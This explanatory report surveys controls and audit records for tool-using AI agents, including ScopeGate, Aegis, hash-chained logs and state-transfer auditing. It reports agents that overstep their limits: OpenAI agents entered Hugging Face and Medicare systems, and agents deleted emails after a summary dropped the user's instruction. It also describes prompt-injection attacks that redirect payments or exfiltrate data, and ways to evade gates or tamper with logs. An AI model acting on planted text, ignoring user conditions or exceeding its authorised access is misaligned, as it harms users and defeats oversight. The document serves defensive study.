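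One example is a tool that changes the bank account where a merchant receives payments. The developer can withhold this tool from the agent, and the software can check that an account number has the right format. Neither control shows whether the account belongs to the merchant or to an attacker. In a test with simulated payments, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a call containing an attacker's account, and LangChain made the change.

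The audit examined specific versions of public source code and tested no live service, so it shows what the software does by default, not how many deployed agents lack protection. Developers can add checks or require human approval. Stripe's customers can also restrict what a key may do, and Stripe's servers may apply further checks that the public code doesn't show.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, runs between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if the operator has listed the tool, any restricted arguments have approved values, any payment is within a limit, and any action that needs protection against repetition has a key to prevent it. ScopeGate stopped the change of account, all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls by a model that could learn from being refused. The prepared attempts had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted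 a payment whose amount was "not a number". Mellafe Zuvic designed both the control and the tests, so independent attackers might find other mistakes.

Such checks matter more with models that are easily misled. Mellafe Zuvic also reports a test of 27 models in which planted instructions presented a forbidden action as part of the task. Cheaper models attempted the action about 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 19 per cent for flagship models. Organisations often choose cheaper models for high-volume work, so that work may need these controls most.

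Progent, a research system from 2025, also applies rules to both the tool and its arguments. For Priya's task, a rule might permit the search tool only for contracts ending this month. Shah and Kathrotia explain that a language model drafts and updates Progent's rules, and ordinary code checks the calls. A program that tests logical conditions helps detect rule changes that would expand the agent's authority, which need approval.

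Mellafe Zuvic's standard would exclude this use of a model. It requires every rule to come from a source that no model has influenced, because planted text that can corrupt a call might also corrupt the rule meant to stop it. Progent's approval step reduces this danger when a change would expand the agent's authority, but it depends on a careful reviewer. Someone also has to check that the initial rules don't already grant too much authority.

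### The cost of detailed rules, and permitted calls with the wrong purpose

Detailed rules take a lot of work to write and maintain. A company with 50 tools and ten kinds of user has 500 combinations to consider, even before it looks at the arguments passed to each tool, and it has to revise the rules when tools or jobs change. Rules that are too strict also block legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests to renew permission encourage broad "remember my approval" grants. If the official route is too burdensome, employees may connect unregistered agents with their own credentials, which leaves the company with even less control.

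Researchers therefore need to measure how much delay and effort a control adds and how many legitimate calls it blocks, as well as how many attacks it stops. ScopeGate blocked none of ten legitimate calls, but ten calls are too few to show how it would affect a busy office. A company could reasonably start by applying controls to payments, deletions and outgoing messages, where mistakes are serious and the list of approved recipients may be short.

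Even good rules can allow a call that serves the wrong purpose. For example, a contract might contain planted text telling Priya's agent to mention another customer's discount in a renewal email. The agent is allowed to read both contracts and draft the email, and the recipient is correct, so every permission check passes. If Priya sends the email without noticing, one customer learns the other's discount. To prevent this, the company would need a rule that each email may use only the recipient's own data, and software that tracks which contract each detail came from.

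Permitted calls can also cause harm in combination. An agent that may read any individual contract could read all of them and work out the company's pricing strategy. Limiting how many contracts it can read would help, but a few revealing ones might be enough. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that stops an agent from combining permitted calls to learn more than its task requires. They conclude that an organisation can detect this overreach only afterwards, by comparing what the agent read with what the user asked it to do.

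## Aegis: checking and signing each tool call before it runs

An organisation needs a record of what an agent read and what its user asked for to compare the two. It would also like to stop harmful calls before they run, but Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out that MCP has no built-in point at which software checks a call against a policy. Microsoft has started an open-source toolkit to add one. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes another open-source tool that checks calls before they run, and it also writes a signed record of each call it checks.

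### Allow, block or hold

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback. Instructions planted in the feedback lead the model to write a database query that reads the users table and then deletes the audit log. Most harnesses would pass this query straight to the database. Monitoring software could record the attempt, but only afterwards.

To use Aegis, a developer adds two lines to the agent's program. These change the software libraries the program uses to communicate with the model, so that every tool call in the model's response goes to Aegis first. Aegis extracts all the text from the call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 layers deep. If the arguments contain more than it can read, it treats the call as suspicious. It compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as attempts to open password files, and then checks the call against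 the organisation's own rules. A rule might allow the agent to read from the database but not change it.

Aegis then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to decide. In another of the paper's examples, a support agent tries to send an email containing a customer's social security number and card number, and Aegis holds the email. A reviewer sees its full text and the reasons for the alert. Until she decides, the agent can't run other tools or send anything more to the model. Aegis waits up to five minutes for her answer, so the organisation needs to have a reviewer available.

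Aegis checks tool calls against fixed patterns and rules, whereas Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model. Planted text can't override fixed rules, but the rules don't take into account what the user wanted. Aegis would probably allow a payment to an attacker's account unless the organisation had written a rule listing the approved accounts.

Aegis also can't check calls that don't pass through the modified libraries. In Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, a gate like this would have checked the agent's command to run its own script, but not what the planted code did once the script ran. It would have missed EchoLeak because the data left without a tool call.

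### What 48 blocked attacks show

Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks, and it blocked all of them. This is a good result, but the test was small, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 6 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If Aegis missed 6 per cent of attacks, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of blocking 48 in a row (0.94⁴⁸). *BioFirewall* (2026), on a safety filter for biological research plans, reports the same kind of limit for its own perfect score. The filter wrongly refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which gives an upper limit of 1.03 per cent on its rate of wrongful refusals.

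The limits for individual types of attack are much weaker:

| Type of attack | Blocked | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious database queries | 11 of 11 | 24% |
| Prompt injection | 11 of 11 | 24% |
| Malicious shell commands | 8 of 8 | 31% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Access to sensitive files | 6 of 6 | 39% |
| Text hidden in deeply nested data | 3 of 3 | 63% |
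| Sending data out | 2 of 2 | 78% |
| All attacks | 48 of 48 | 6% |

Data leaks are the main worry in cases like EchoLeak, and the test included only two of them. The pattern for leaks matches transfers of more than 5 kilobytes to an outside address, but a patient's diagnosis fits in far less than that. Aegis has other patterns for personal data, but they match fixed formats, such as card numbers, and wouldn't catch a diagnosis written as an ordinary sentence.

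Even the 6 per cent limit is optimistic, since it assumes that the 48 attacks are a random sample of those Aegis will face. The researchers took the attacks from published techniques, wrote Aegis's patterns themselves, and tested no attacker who could see a refusal and try again. They acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. The earlier tests of twelve popular defences showed how much difference adapted attacks can make. Fixed patterns can also fail in simple ways. One of the paper's sample rules is meant to block database commands such as DELETE, but as printed it matches only capital letters, and databases also accept them in lower case. Aegis's other checks might still catch a lower-case command.

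Aegis wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 per cent. All six were database queries containing "or", such as a search for customers in France or Spain, because some attacks use the same construction. If an agent makes 50 calls in a run and each has this chance of a false alarm, about 45 per cent of runs will have at least one. An organisation can make an exception for the database tool, but this weakens the check on that tool.

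*Parallax* (2026) reports a larger test of a similar gate, which blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate calls. The three it missed were ambiguous actions, such as a web request to a plausible-looking address. Stricter settings stopped all 280 attacks but also blocked 36 per cent of the legitimate calls, which would soon lead users to look for a way around the gate.

Aegis's checks add little delay compared with the model's response time, which is commonly between 1 and 30 seconds. Over 1,000 calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. The researchers ran everything locally, so a gate on a distant server would be slower. The figures also don't include the time a held call waits for a reviewer.

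### Five conditions for an audit

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), two of whom also built Aegis, ask what a record must contain for an auditor to reach a verdict that stands up to challenge. Their example is an agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email for an employee. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have. The auditor has to answer five questions, each of which depends on a different property of the record.

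| Condition | Auditor's question | What Aegis provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The tool's name, full arguments, output, time and the gate's decision |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Separate entries for calls that it allowed, blocked or held, and for approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it break a rule? | The result of each rule that software can check |
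| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The agent that made the call and its session, but not the full chain behind it |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Signed entries in a hash chain |

A log can list every action and still lack details an auditor needs. For example, if it records that an agent queried the customer database but omits the query and the result, the auditor knows only that a query took place. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately how many relevant actions appear in the log and how much of the necessary detail each entry contains.

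An auditor may need to see earlier attempts to interpret an action. Suppose the gate blocked the agent's first draft of the email, the agent reworded it, and a person approved the second version. If the log contained only the final email, it would look like a normal approved message. If the log also contained the first draft, the auditor could ask whether the agent removed the confidential material or just phrased it in a way the gate didn't recognise. Aegis would record both attempts, although it can't capture what happens between tool calls.

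The table shows a gap in how Aegis tracks responsibility. If Priya's agent gives part of a task to a sub-agent and the sub-agent sends the email, Aegis identifies the sub-agent and the session but doesn't trace the request back to Priya. The signed delegation credentials described earlier could supply this link if the gate recorded them with each call.

To count as auditable under this framework, a system must reach a minimum score on each condition. The deploying organisation chooses the minimums, and the paper offers no guidance on where to set them, so an organisation could pick scores its system already meets. Some of the scores are also hard to calculate. The share of actions that appear in the log depends on the total number of actions, which can't be found from the log alone because it may have missed some. For emails, the organisation could count the messages on its mail server. If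 the server sent 41 and the gate recorded 40, one message bypassed the gate or its log entry has disappeared.

### One missing field

Suppose a company has a rule that emails containing customer data need prior approval. To check compliance, an auditor needs to know when the agent sent each email, whether it contained customer data, and whether and when someone approved it. The log has all of this except the approvals. The agent sent 200 emails on Monday, and 30 contained customer data. The auditor can clear the other 170, but she can't tell whether any of the 30 broke the rule. More detail about the emails, or another year of logs with the same fields, wouldn't help her.

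Nian and colleagues state this as a general result. If a field that a rule needs is missing from every relevant entry, the outcome for that rule is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". They concede that this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition, which requires every field to be present. In practice, an auditor can sometimes reach a verdict even when a field is missing. If the log shows that an email had prior approval but not whether it contained customer data, she can still conclude that the email complied, because it would have been allowed either way.

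Still, the result is useful because an organisation can apply it before anything goes wrong. The organisation can list the fields each of its rules needs and check whether its software records them. A later investigation cannot recover an approval field that the software never wrote and that left no trace elsewhere.

An empty approval field causes a similar problem. If the software writes an entry only when someone approves an email, a missing entry could mean that nobody approved it or that the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of stages such as approval.

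A field can also be present but wrong. Aegis recognises 11 types of personal data, mostly by their format. If an agent's email tells one customer about another's discount, Aegis might record that the email contained no customer data, and the auditor would wrongly clear it. The framework covers only rules that software can check from recorded fields. Nian and colleagues leave to future research any rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

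### Hash chains, signatures and outside witnesses

All of this assumes that nobody has changed the log since the software wrote it. Aegis links its log entries in a hash chain, as Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail does for events in a model's lifecycle. The three entries below show how this works, using invented four-character hashes. Real hashes are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Previous entry's hash | Own hash |
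| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Agent reads a customer's file | None | a41c |
| 2 | Agent emails customer data without approval | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | Agent opens a calendar | 7be2 | d903 |

Each hash covers the entry's content and the previous hash. Suppose a manager changes entry 2 to say "with approval". When an auditor recalculates the entry's hash, she gets, say, 5f18, which doesn't match the stored 7be2. If the manager also replaces the stored hash with 5f18, entry 3 still refers to 7be2, so the auditor finds the mismatch there.

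The manager would do better to delete entry 2, link entry 3 to a41c and calculate a new hash for it, say 1c6b. The log would then have two entries, and every hash would match. An auditor with only this file couldn't tell that it ever contained a third entry.

Aegis signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who can alter the log but doesn't have the private key can't sign the new version of entry 3. But an organisation that runs Aegis itself may hold the private keys, and could then sign a shortened log as easily as the original. Nian and colleagues place Aegis at the top of their four-level scale of integrity because its records are signed, but even this level doesn't stop the holder of the keys from deleting entries.

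The remedy is an outside witness who regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes this arrangement for an open-source logging package by Brian Kuan. In the example, the witness would have stored "3 entries, d903". The shortened log has two entries and ends in 1c6b, so the auditor can see that an entry is missing. If the log has since grown to 500 entries, the auditor can use the stored count to find entry 3 and compare its hash with the witness's.

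A witness protects only what it has already covered. If it stores the numbers once an hour, the manager can delete an entry and reseal the chain before it stores them again. It also can't detect an action that the software never recorded, or an entry that was false when it was made. The witness has to be independent, because one that the operator runs gives customers no extra assurance. Kuan intends to fund his work by selling a hosted witness service, so he stands to gain from this argument, but the example above shows that it is correct.

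The chain also protects only the fields that go into the hash. In the code that Yuan and colleagues print, these are the entry's identifier, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous hash, but not the gate's decision or any human approval. If the released software works the same way, someone could change "blocked" to "allowed", or add an approval that never happened, and every hash would still match. For the rule about customer data, that would leave the most important field unprotected. A simple fix is to include the decision and the approval in the hash, or write them as separate entries in the chain.

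IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal rather than an internet standard, goes further on approvals. Today, an approval is typically a click that the operator's software stores in a database the operator can alter. Under the draft, the approver would sign the exact action with their own key before it runs. A hospital then couldn't invent a clinician's approval without her key, though her signature wouldn't show that she had read the order.

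Detailed records can expose private data. Aegis's log contains the full text of the support agent's email, including the social security number, which makes the log worth stealing. Kuan's package keeps hashes and redacted summaries instead of the original values. These are safer to store, but an investigator couldn't use them to find a planted sentence. Nian and colleagues recognise the conflict between detailed records and data protection law but don't resolve it. One reasonable compromise is to store the full text separately, with tighter access and an earlier deletion date, and keep only its hash in the chain.

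### A security scan of six open-source projects

A gate records calls as they happen, but an organisation can look for some problems before it deploys an agent. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a static scanner, which examines an agent's code and settings without running them. The scanner looks for passwords left in files, MCP settings that grant too much access, and tools that pass unchecked input to dangerous operations. For example, a calculator tool might take any text the model gives it and run it as code.

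In the researchers' own benchmark of 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners found 10 and 11. However, Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, so it can miss a flaw that spans several, and it examines Python code much more thoroughly than other languages.

Nian and colleagues report that the scanner produced 617 findings in six well-known open-source agent projects. It rated 269 of them critical, and 64 per cent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue that projects lacking basic security are unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit.

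That may be true, but the number is a poor measure of auditability. A project could keep an excellent log of every call to an unsafe calculator tool, or have no findings and record nothing. The choice of projects matters too. At least two of the six, Generative Agents and MLAgentBench, came out of research on simulated behaviour and on testing models, so nobody would expect them to keep the records that a hospital needs. Nian and colleagues call the findings a proxy rather than a direct measurement.

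The count also comes from a scanner, which can raise false alarms. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in its highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a competing tool, reports that Agent Audit produced many false positives and identified no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, where a third tool identified three. AgentLens's developers had a reason to make a rival look bad, but they are right that someone has to test whether an attacker could actually exploit a finding.

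### Finding the author when the logs are missing

Sometimes an investigator has only the finished text. For example, several agents may have contributed to a report that an employee then pasted into an email, while the logs stayed in another company's system. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to work out which agent wrote which passage.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from candidates with different probabilities. Under this method, each agent has a secret key that makes some tokens slightly more likely, depending on the key and the words just before. The change is meant to be too small to harm the writing, but over a long enough passage the agent's favoured tokens appear more often than chance would explain. An auditor who holds all the keys scores each stretch of text against each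 agent's key and marks a boundary where the best match changes from one agent to another.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8 and 86.7 per cent of tokens to the right agent. A separate test used transcripts of failed tasks to measure how well the method could identify the agent responsible for the failure. With all the agents' names removed, it led to the right agent in 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 4.2 per cent for the alternatives. The two sets of figures measure different things, so the gap between them isn't a drop in accuracy, but it does show that finding the author of a passage is much easier than finding out who caused a failure.

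The method is wrong more than three times in four, so a forum couldn't hold anyone responsible based on it, though an investigator might use it to decide where to look first. It also works only if every agent had a key in advance and used it honestly, which rules out an attacker's agent and most agents belonging to other companies. Nian and colleagues tested accidental damage to the evidence, such as missing names and shuffled boundaries, but not deliberate attempts to remove the signal.

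Even perfect attribution of the text wouldn't show which agent sent the email with the customer data, because one agent may have drafted it and another sent it. It also wouldn't show whether a person approved the email before it was sent.

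## State-transfer auditing: what a log of tool calls leaves out

Aegis records what an agent does through its tools, but a harmful call often results from what the harness did between calls. Suppose Priya asks her agent to suggest emails for deletion and tells it to delete nothing until she agrees. The conversation grows long, the harness replaces it with a summary that omits her condition, and the agent deletes ten emails. A tool-call log would show ten permitted deletions, but not that Priya had forbidden them or that her instruction had disappeared from the prompt.

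Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record whenever it moves information from one place to another. They call each such move a state transfer.

### Eight transfers between four stores

State-transfer auditing divides an agent's information among four stores. The working context is the prompt and anything the model's server has saved from processing it. Session history is the full transcript of the run, and persistent memory lasts from one run to the next. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, websites and databases. The harness moves information among these stores in eight ways.

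| Transfer | What the harness does | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | Puts a web page, file or tool result into the prompt | The page contains planted instructions |
| Context assembly | Loads rule files, tool descriptions and saved memories | It loads a memory that doesn't apply to this task |
| Compaction | Replaces older conversation with a summary | The summary omits one of the user's conditions |
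| Memory write | Saves a note for later runs | The note repeats an unverified claim |
| Consolidation | Extracts and merges notes in memory | The merged note no longer shows who made the claim |
| Action | Runs a tool call | The call has an effect that nobody authorised |
| Rollback | Returns the system to an earlier state | The files go back, but the server's saved data doesn't |
| Delegation | Gives part of the task to a sub-agent | The sub-agent gets more permissions than it needs |

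A transfer can fail by admitting unchecked content, by losing something in a rewrite, or by restoring an earlier state incompletely. These failures can build on each other. For example, a very long web page fills the prompt, so the harness has to summarise sooner and may lose a condition. If it then saves notes from the summary, it stores any mistakes in the summary as facts.

EchoLeak was a case of unchecked content. Incomplete restoration and the loss of information during rewriting have received less attention, and a tool-call log contains almost no trace of either.

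### Conditions lost in a summary

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment much like Priya's example. A reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails prompted the experiment. The researchers asked an agent to suggest deletions and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." After the harness compacted the conversation, the agent received a scripted message that told it to continue but didn't authorise any deletion. The researchers ran 100 sessions, combining 20 random starting points with five wordings of this message.

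The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary had kept the user's condition in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 and in 28 of the other 75. When the researchers repeated the condition after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Keeping an instruction in the prompt therefore helps a lot, but the agent may still disobey it.

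In a larger test, they inserted conditions into conversations that were mostly about 100,000 tokens long, and the summaries kept 17 per cent of them on average. This figure is probably too low for a good commercial product, because it includes two methods that don't use a language model to write the summary and kept almost nothing. Many of the conversations were also made by joining separate ones together, which makes a single condition easier to overlook. One commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent depending on the setting. Inserting artificial conditions doesn't fully explain the loss, though, because no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of the conditions already present in a set of coding tasks.

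*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller losses in 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary kept 81 per cent of 269 user constraints. The lost constraints were often ones an auditor would care about. The summaries lost 6 per cent of requirements about what to build, 36 per cent of instructions about how to work, and 37 per cent of limits on what the agent should leave alone. A likely reason is that an agent can work out what it was building from the files it has written, but a limit may exist only in the conversation.

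Repeated compaction can remove more rules. Salle and colleagues also gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The agents that broke the rules had started doing so before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they began. Compacting earlier and more often made little difference to how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed their tasks. An organisation that monitors only whether its agents finish their work could therefore lose many of its rules without noticing.

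Wang and colleagues address this by having a small language model read the user's messages and copy any conditions into a separate list, which the harness adds to each summary. The list kept over 90 per cent of the conditions. Shah and Kathrotia recommend making the list before any outside content enters the prompt, so that planted text can't change it. The harness can then check every summary against the list and record which conditions remain.

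### Notes that lose their source

Consolidation can preserve a claim but lose the limits on its use. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a third-party report that a user lives in Seattle. The harness stores "The user lives in Seattle", just as it would if the user had said so. In a later task, the agent relies on this record to change the address in her profile. Even if the claim is true, only her own statement should have authorised that change.

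They tested seven methods of writing memories with seven language models, and claims gained authority in this way in 48 of the 49 combinations. A combination counted if at least one of its 350 claims gained authority, and the one exception had stored none of them. On average, 17.8 per cent of the claims gained authority, 8.2 per cent were stored with their limits intact, and the harness left out the remaining 74 per cent.

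In a test that ran from the original conversation to the agent's later action, the agent took a prohibited action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9 per cent). It took none when the harness stored a label with each memory showing what the memory's source could authorise. The agent completed about 40 per cent of its permitted tasks with or without the labels.

The harness has to attach the label when it writes the memory, because the wording of "The user lives in Seattle" doesn't show where it came from. A language model identified the source message for each memory, and 98.7 per cent of the resulting labels were correct. At that rate, an organisation with a million memories would have about 13,000 wrong labels.

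### Rejected work that stays on the server

When a model reads a prompt, its server calculates intermediate results for each token and can keep them in a KV cache to avoid processing the whole prompt again at the next step. Suppose an agent explores an option, the user rejects it, and the harness deletes that part of the transcript. If the server continues with the old cache, the model is still using results calculated from the deleted text.

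In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this with seven open-weight models in nine situations each. The rejected text named an attacker as the recipient of a confidential document, while the user's task authorised sending it only to the finance desk. With the old cache, the agent sent the document to the attacker in 25 of the 63 cases. In all 63, the text sent to the model at that step did not contain the attacker's name. Rebuilding the cache from the remaining transcript prevented every failure.

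Of the seven models, two failed in all nine situations and three failed in none. All seven were fairly small, with at most 36 billion parameters, so the failure rate is weak evidence about leading commercial models. The problem arises only when an application keeps a session's cache through a rollback. Many servers avoid it by reusing cached results only for text in the new request. Zhang and Yang list the caches of commercial providers as unknown.

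Where this happens, it can badly mislead an investigator. The saved request looks harmless, and the agent's framework may correctly report that it removed the rejected text. Rerunning the saved prompt is a good test for planted instructions, but the rerun would start with a clean cache. In the experiment, the agent never sent the document to the attacker when it started with a clean cache, so the investigator might conclude that the agent had made an unrelated error. To find the real cause, she would need a record of which cache the server was using.

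### The proposed record

Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to write the same kind of record for every transfer, in a hash chain outside the agent's reach. It has six groups of fields:

1. The type of transfer, the step and session, the time, and the previous record's hash.
2. The component that made the transfer, the person or organisation responsible, and any permission it relied on, including how often the system has used an approval.
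3. The content that went in, identified by hashes, with labels for how trustworthy and how confidential it was.
4. The content that came out, with the same kinds of labels and a pointer to the full text.
5. The checks that the harness ran and their results, the user's conditions then in force, and details specific to the transfer.
6. For actions and rollbacks, the saved versions of the environment, transcript and memory, and the server cache that belongs with them.

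If a commercial provider hides its cache, the last item is recorded as unavailable. The model's written reasoning cannot replace any part of the record, because that reasoning may be as unreliable as the Replit agent's statements about the deleted database.

The paper's worked example is a five-step chain, which can be applied to Priya's agent. Priya has told the agent never to email a customer without showing her the draft.

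1. While researching a customer, the agent reads a web page with a planted instruction to send contract details to an outside address.
2. The page is so long that the harness compacts the conversation, and the summary omits Priya's rule.
3. The harness saves a note to memory that includes the planted instruction.
4. In a session the following week, the harness loads the note, and the agent emails the contract details to the outside address.
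5. Someone notices and restores the agent's workspace, but the server keeps the old cache.

A tool-call log would show the email and perhaps the visit to the page a week earlier, with nothing to connect them. With transfer records, an auditor could trace the email to the memory that was in the agent's prompt at the time, and trace that memory to the first session and the web page. The compaction record would show that Priya's rule was in force before the summary and missing afterwards. The rollback record would show that nobody replaced the cache, so the restored agent may still be working from the planted text.

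These findings concern different parties. Priya gave a clear rule. The harness's developer has to explain why the harness saved text from a web page as a note and lost her instruction, and whoever restored the workspace has to explain why they left the cache in place. If the auditor had only the tool-call log, Priya would be the obvious person to blame.

### Locating the faulty step

The step that caused a failure is hard to find from ordinary logs. Shah and Kathrotia cite Who&When, a collection of failure logs from groups of agents, on which the best of three early methods identified the right step in only 14.2 per cent of cases. They couldn't test their own proposal on Who&When because its logs don't contain the transfers inside the harness.

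They therefore built a working version of the recording software and created 240 runs of their own, half of them harmless and half with a planted fault. There were six kinds of fault, with 20 runs of each:

- planted instructions with a false source
- lost conditions in a summary
- memories that gained authority
- reuse of an old approval after a rollback
- a rollback that left the server's cache in place
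- violations of a sub-agent's permissions or of the rules for untrusted content

The comparisons included one with a log of tool calls and one with traces in the style of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording each operation in a program as a timed entry.

| Records | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty runs with the correct step identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenTelemetry-style traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
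| Tool-call log | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Fixed checks are ordinary comparisons that don't need a language model. For example, the harness can search a summary for the account numbers from the original conversation. These checks missed only the faults in which paraphrasing the summary dropped a condition but kept all such identifiers. A language model can often catch those faults by comparing the meaning of each condition with the summary, but that adds another model call.

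Shah and Kathrotia also removed parts of the record to see how much each contributed. With the full record, they could identify the correct step in 98.3 per cent of faulty runs. This fell to 48.3 per cent without the links between input and output content, 65 per cent without the permission and cache details, and 83.3 per cent without the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite. An organisation that can't record everything should probably start with permissions and the sources of content, since many controls also depend on them.

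The fixed part of the recording adds little time or storage. The median delay was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight transfer types, and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. A run with a thousand transfers, evenly divided among the eight types, would take about 0.02 seconds longer. Records averaged 524 bytes, so the same run would produce about half a megabyte. These figures exclude the model calls and the full text stored elsewhere. Agents that operate a screen need much more space because an auditor would want the original screenshots, and a thousand of those can take up hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes.

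### How far to trust the 98 per cent

The test shows that the records contain enough information to trace the kinds of failure they were designed for, but it gives much less reason to expect a 98 per cent result in practice. Shah and Kathrotia designed the record around eight transfers, planted faults in those transfers, and wrote the checks. A tool-call log has no field for a lost condition or an old cache, so it was bound to miss such faults. Comparing the result with Who&When's 14.2 per cent would be even less fair, because that collection wasn't built around faults in these transfers. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge their system still needs testing on live agents in real organisations.

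Some failures happen even when every transfer is correct. In the PocketOS case, the harness may have moved all the information correctly, and the agent still made a disastrous choice. An investigator could locate the step without learning why the model took it.

The comparison with OpenTelemetry is also about the fields in a log, not the technology. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a harness can write their records as entries in existing tracing software, so an organisation may be able to extend the traces it already has. The standard is still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", and Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions had no official release as of 21 August.

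Shah and Kathrotia's threat model excludes an operator who can rewrite the store, or a compromised harness or model server. This is a more serious limit for accountability, because their design protects the records from the agent and from outsiders who plant text, but not from the organisation that has to answer for them. An outside witness, as described for Aegis, would reduce this risk. An attacker might also steer the agent onto a route the harness doesn't log, or flood the log with events, and the paper leaves both problems open.

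### Replaying logs that lack approvals

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, provide independent evidence that missing fields cause trouble. They used recorded runs from public safety tests rather than planting faults to compare logging methods. They replayed these runs through a monitor, a program that checks a series of events against rules. A typical rule required an agent to have approval before deleting something or making a payment.

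The monitor flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. It also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3 per cent. On banking tasks, it flagged 97.4 per cent of the successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of the harmless runs. The false alarms occurred because none of AgentDojo's 6,899 runs contained a recorded approval, so a rule against unapproved payments applied to every payment. OpenTelemetry-style traces caused many false alarms in Shah and Kathrotia's test for the same reason.

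The logs also recorded the order of events but not their times. An auditor can't use such a log to check a rule that a patient's consent to share her data lasts for 24 hours, because consent given 12 hours earlier looks the same as consent given 48 hours earlier.

Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient hadn't appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with flagging every transfer, this reduced false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44 to 24 per cent, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70 per cent. A single planted line that looked like an earlier record stopped the simple version of this rule from flagging 94 per cent of the transfers it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers then changed the rule to exempt a recipient only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had actually made. This defeated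 the planted line without changing the detection or false-alarm rates, though an attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still evade the rule.

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the approval and the state before and after the action. An approval field wouldn't have helped with AgentDojo. The user sends only one message, at the start of each run, so nobody can approve what the agent later proposes.

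The comparison covered 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent is instructed to ask before it changes a booking or an order. In 52.5 per cent of those runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change. τ-bench has no approval tool either, but its agents stop and ask. A hospital that wants approvals in its log would likewise have to design its ordering agent to pause and ask before it starts a new drug, so that there is an answer to record.

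## The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents: evidence, attribution and notice across organisations

The logs described so far each belong to one organisation, which can search them when something goes wrong. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond the environment OpenAI had authorised for them. In one, they entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. In the other, they accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI held the agents' records, but the records of the systems they entered were elsewhere, so no single organisation could give a full account.

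The two affected organisations waited very different lengths of time to hear that OpenAI's agents were involved:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' first access | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned of its agents' part | 20 July | August |
| Affected side received notice | 20 July | 10 September |
| From access to notice | 9 days | 84 days |

The nine days cover only the July intrusion. On 26 May, other agents had used publicly exposed login tokens of Hugging Face users to create material on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the two.

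### How two investigations met

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous system of agents. Hugging Face had already removed the intruder, replaced the affected credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. It knew that the agents had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but not which model they used or who was running them.

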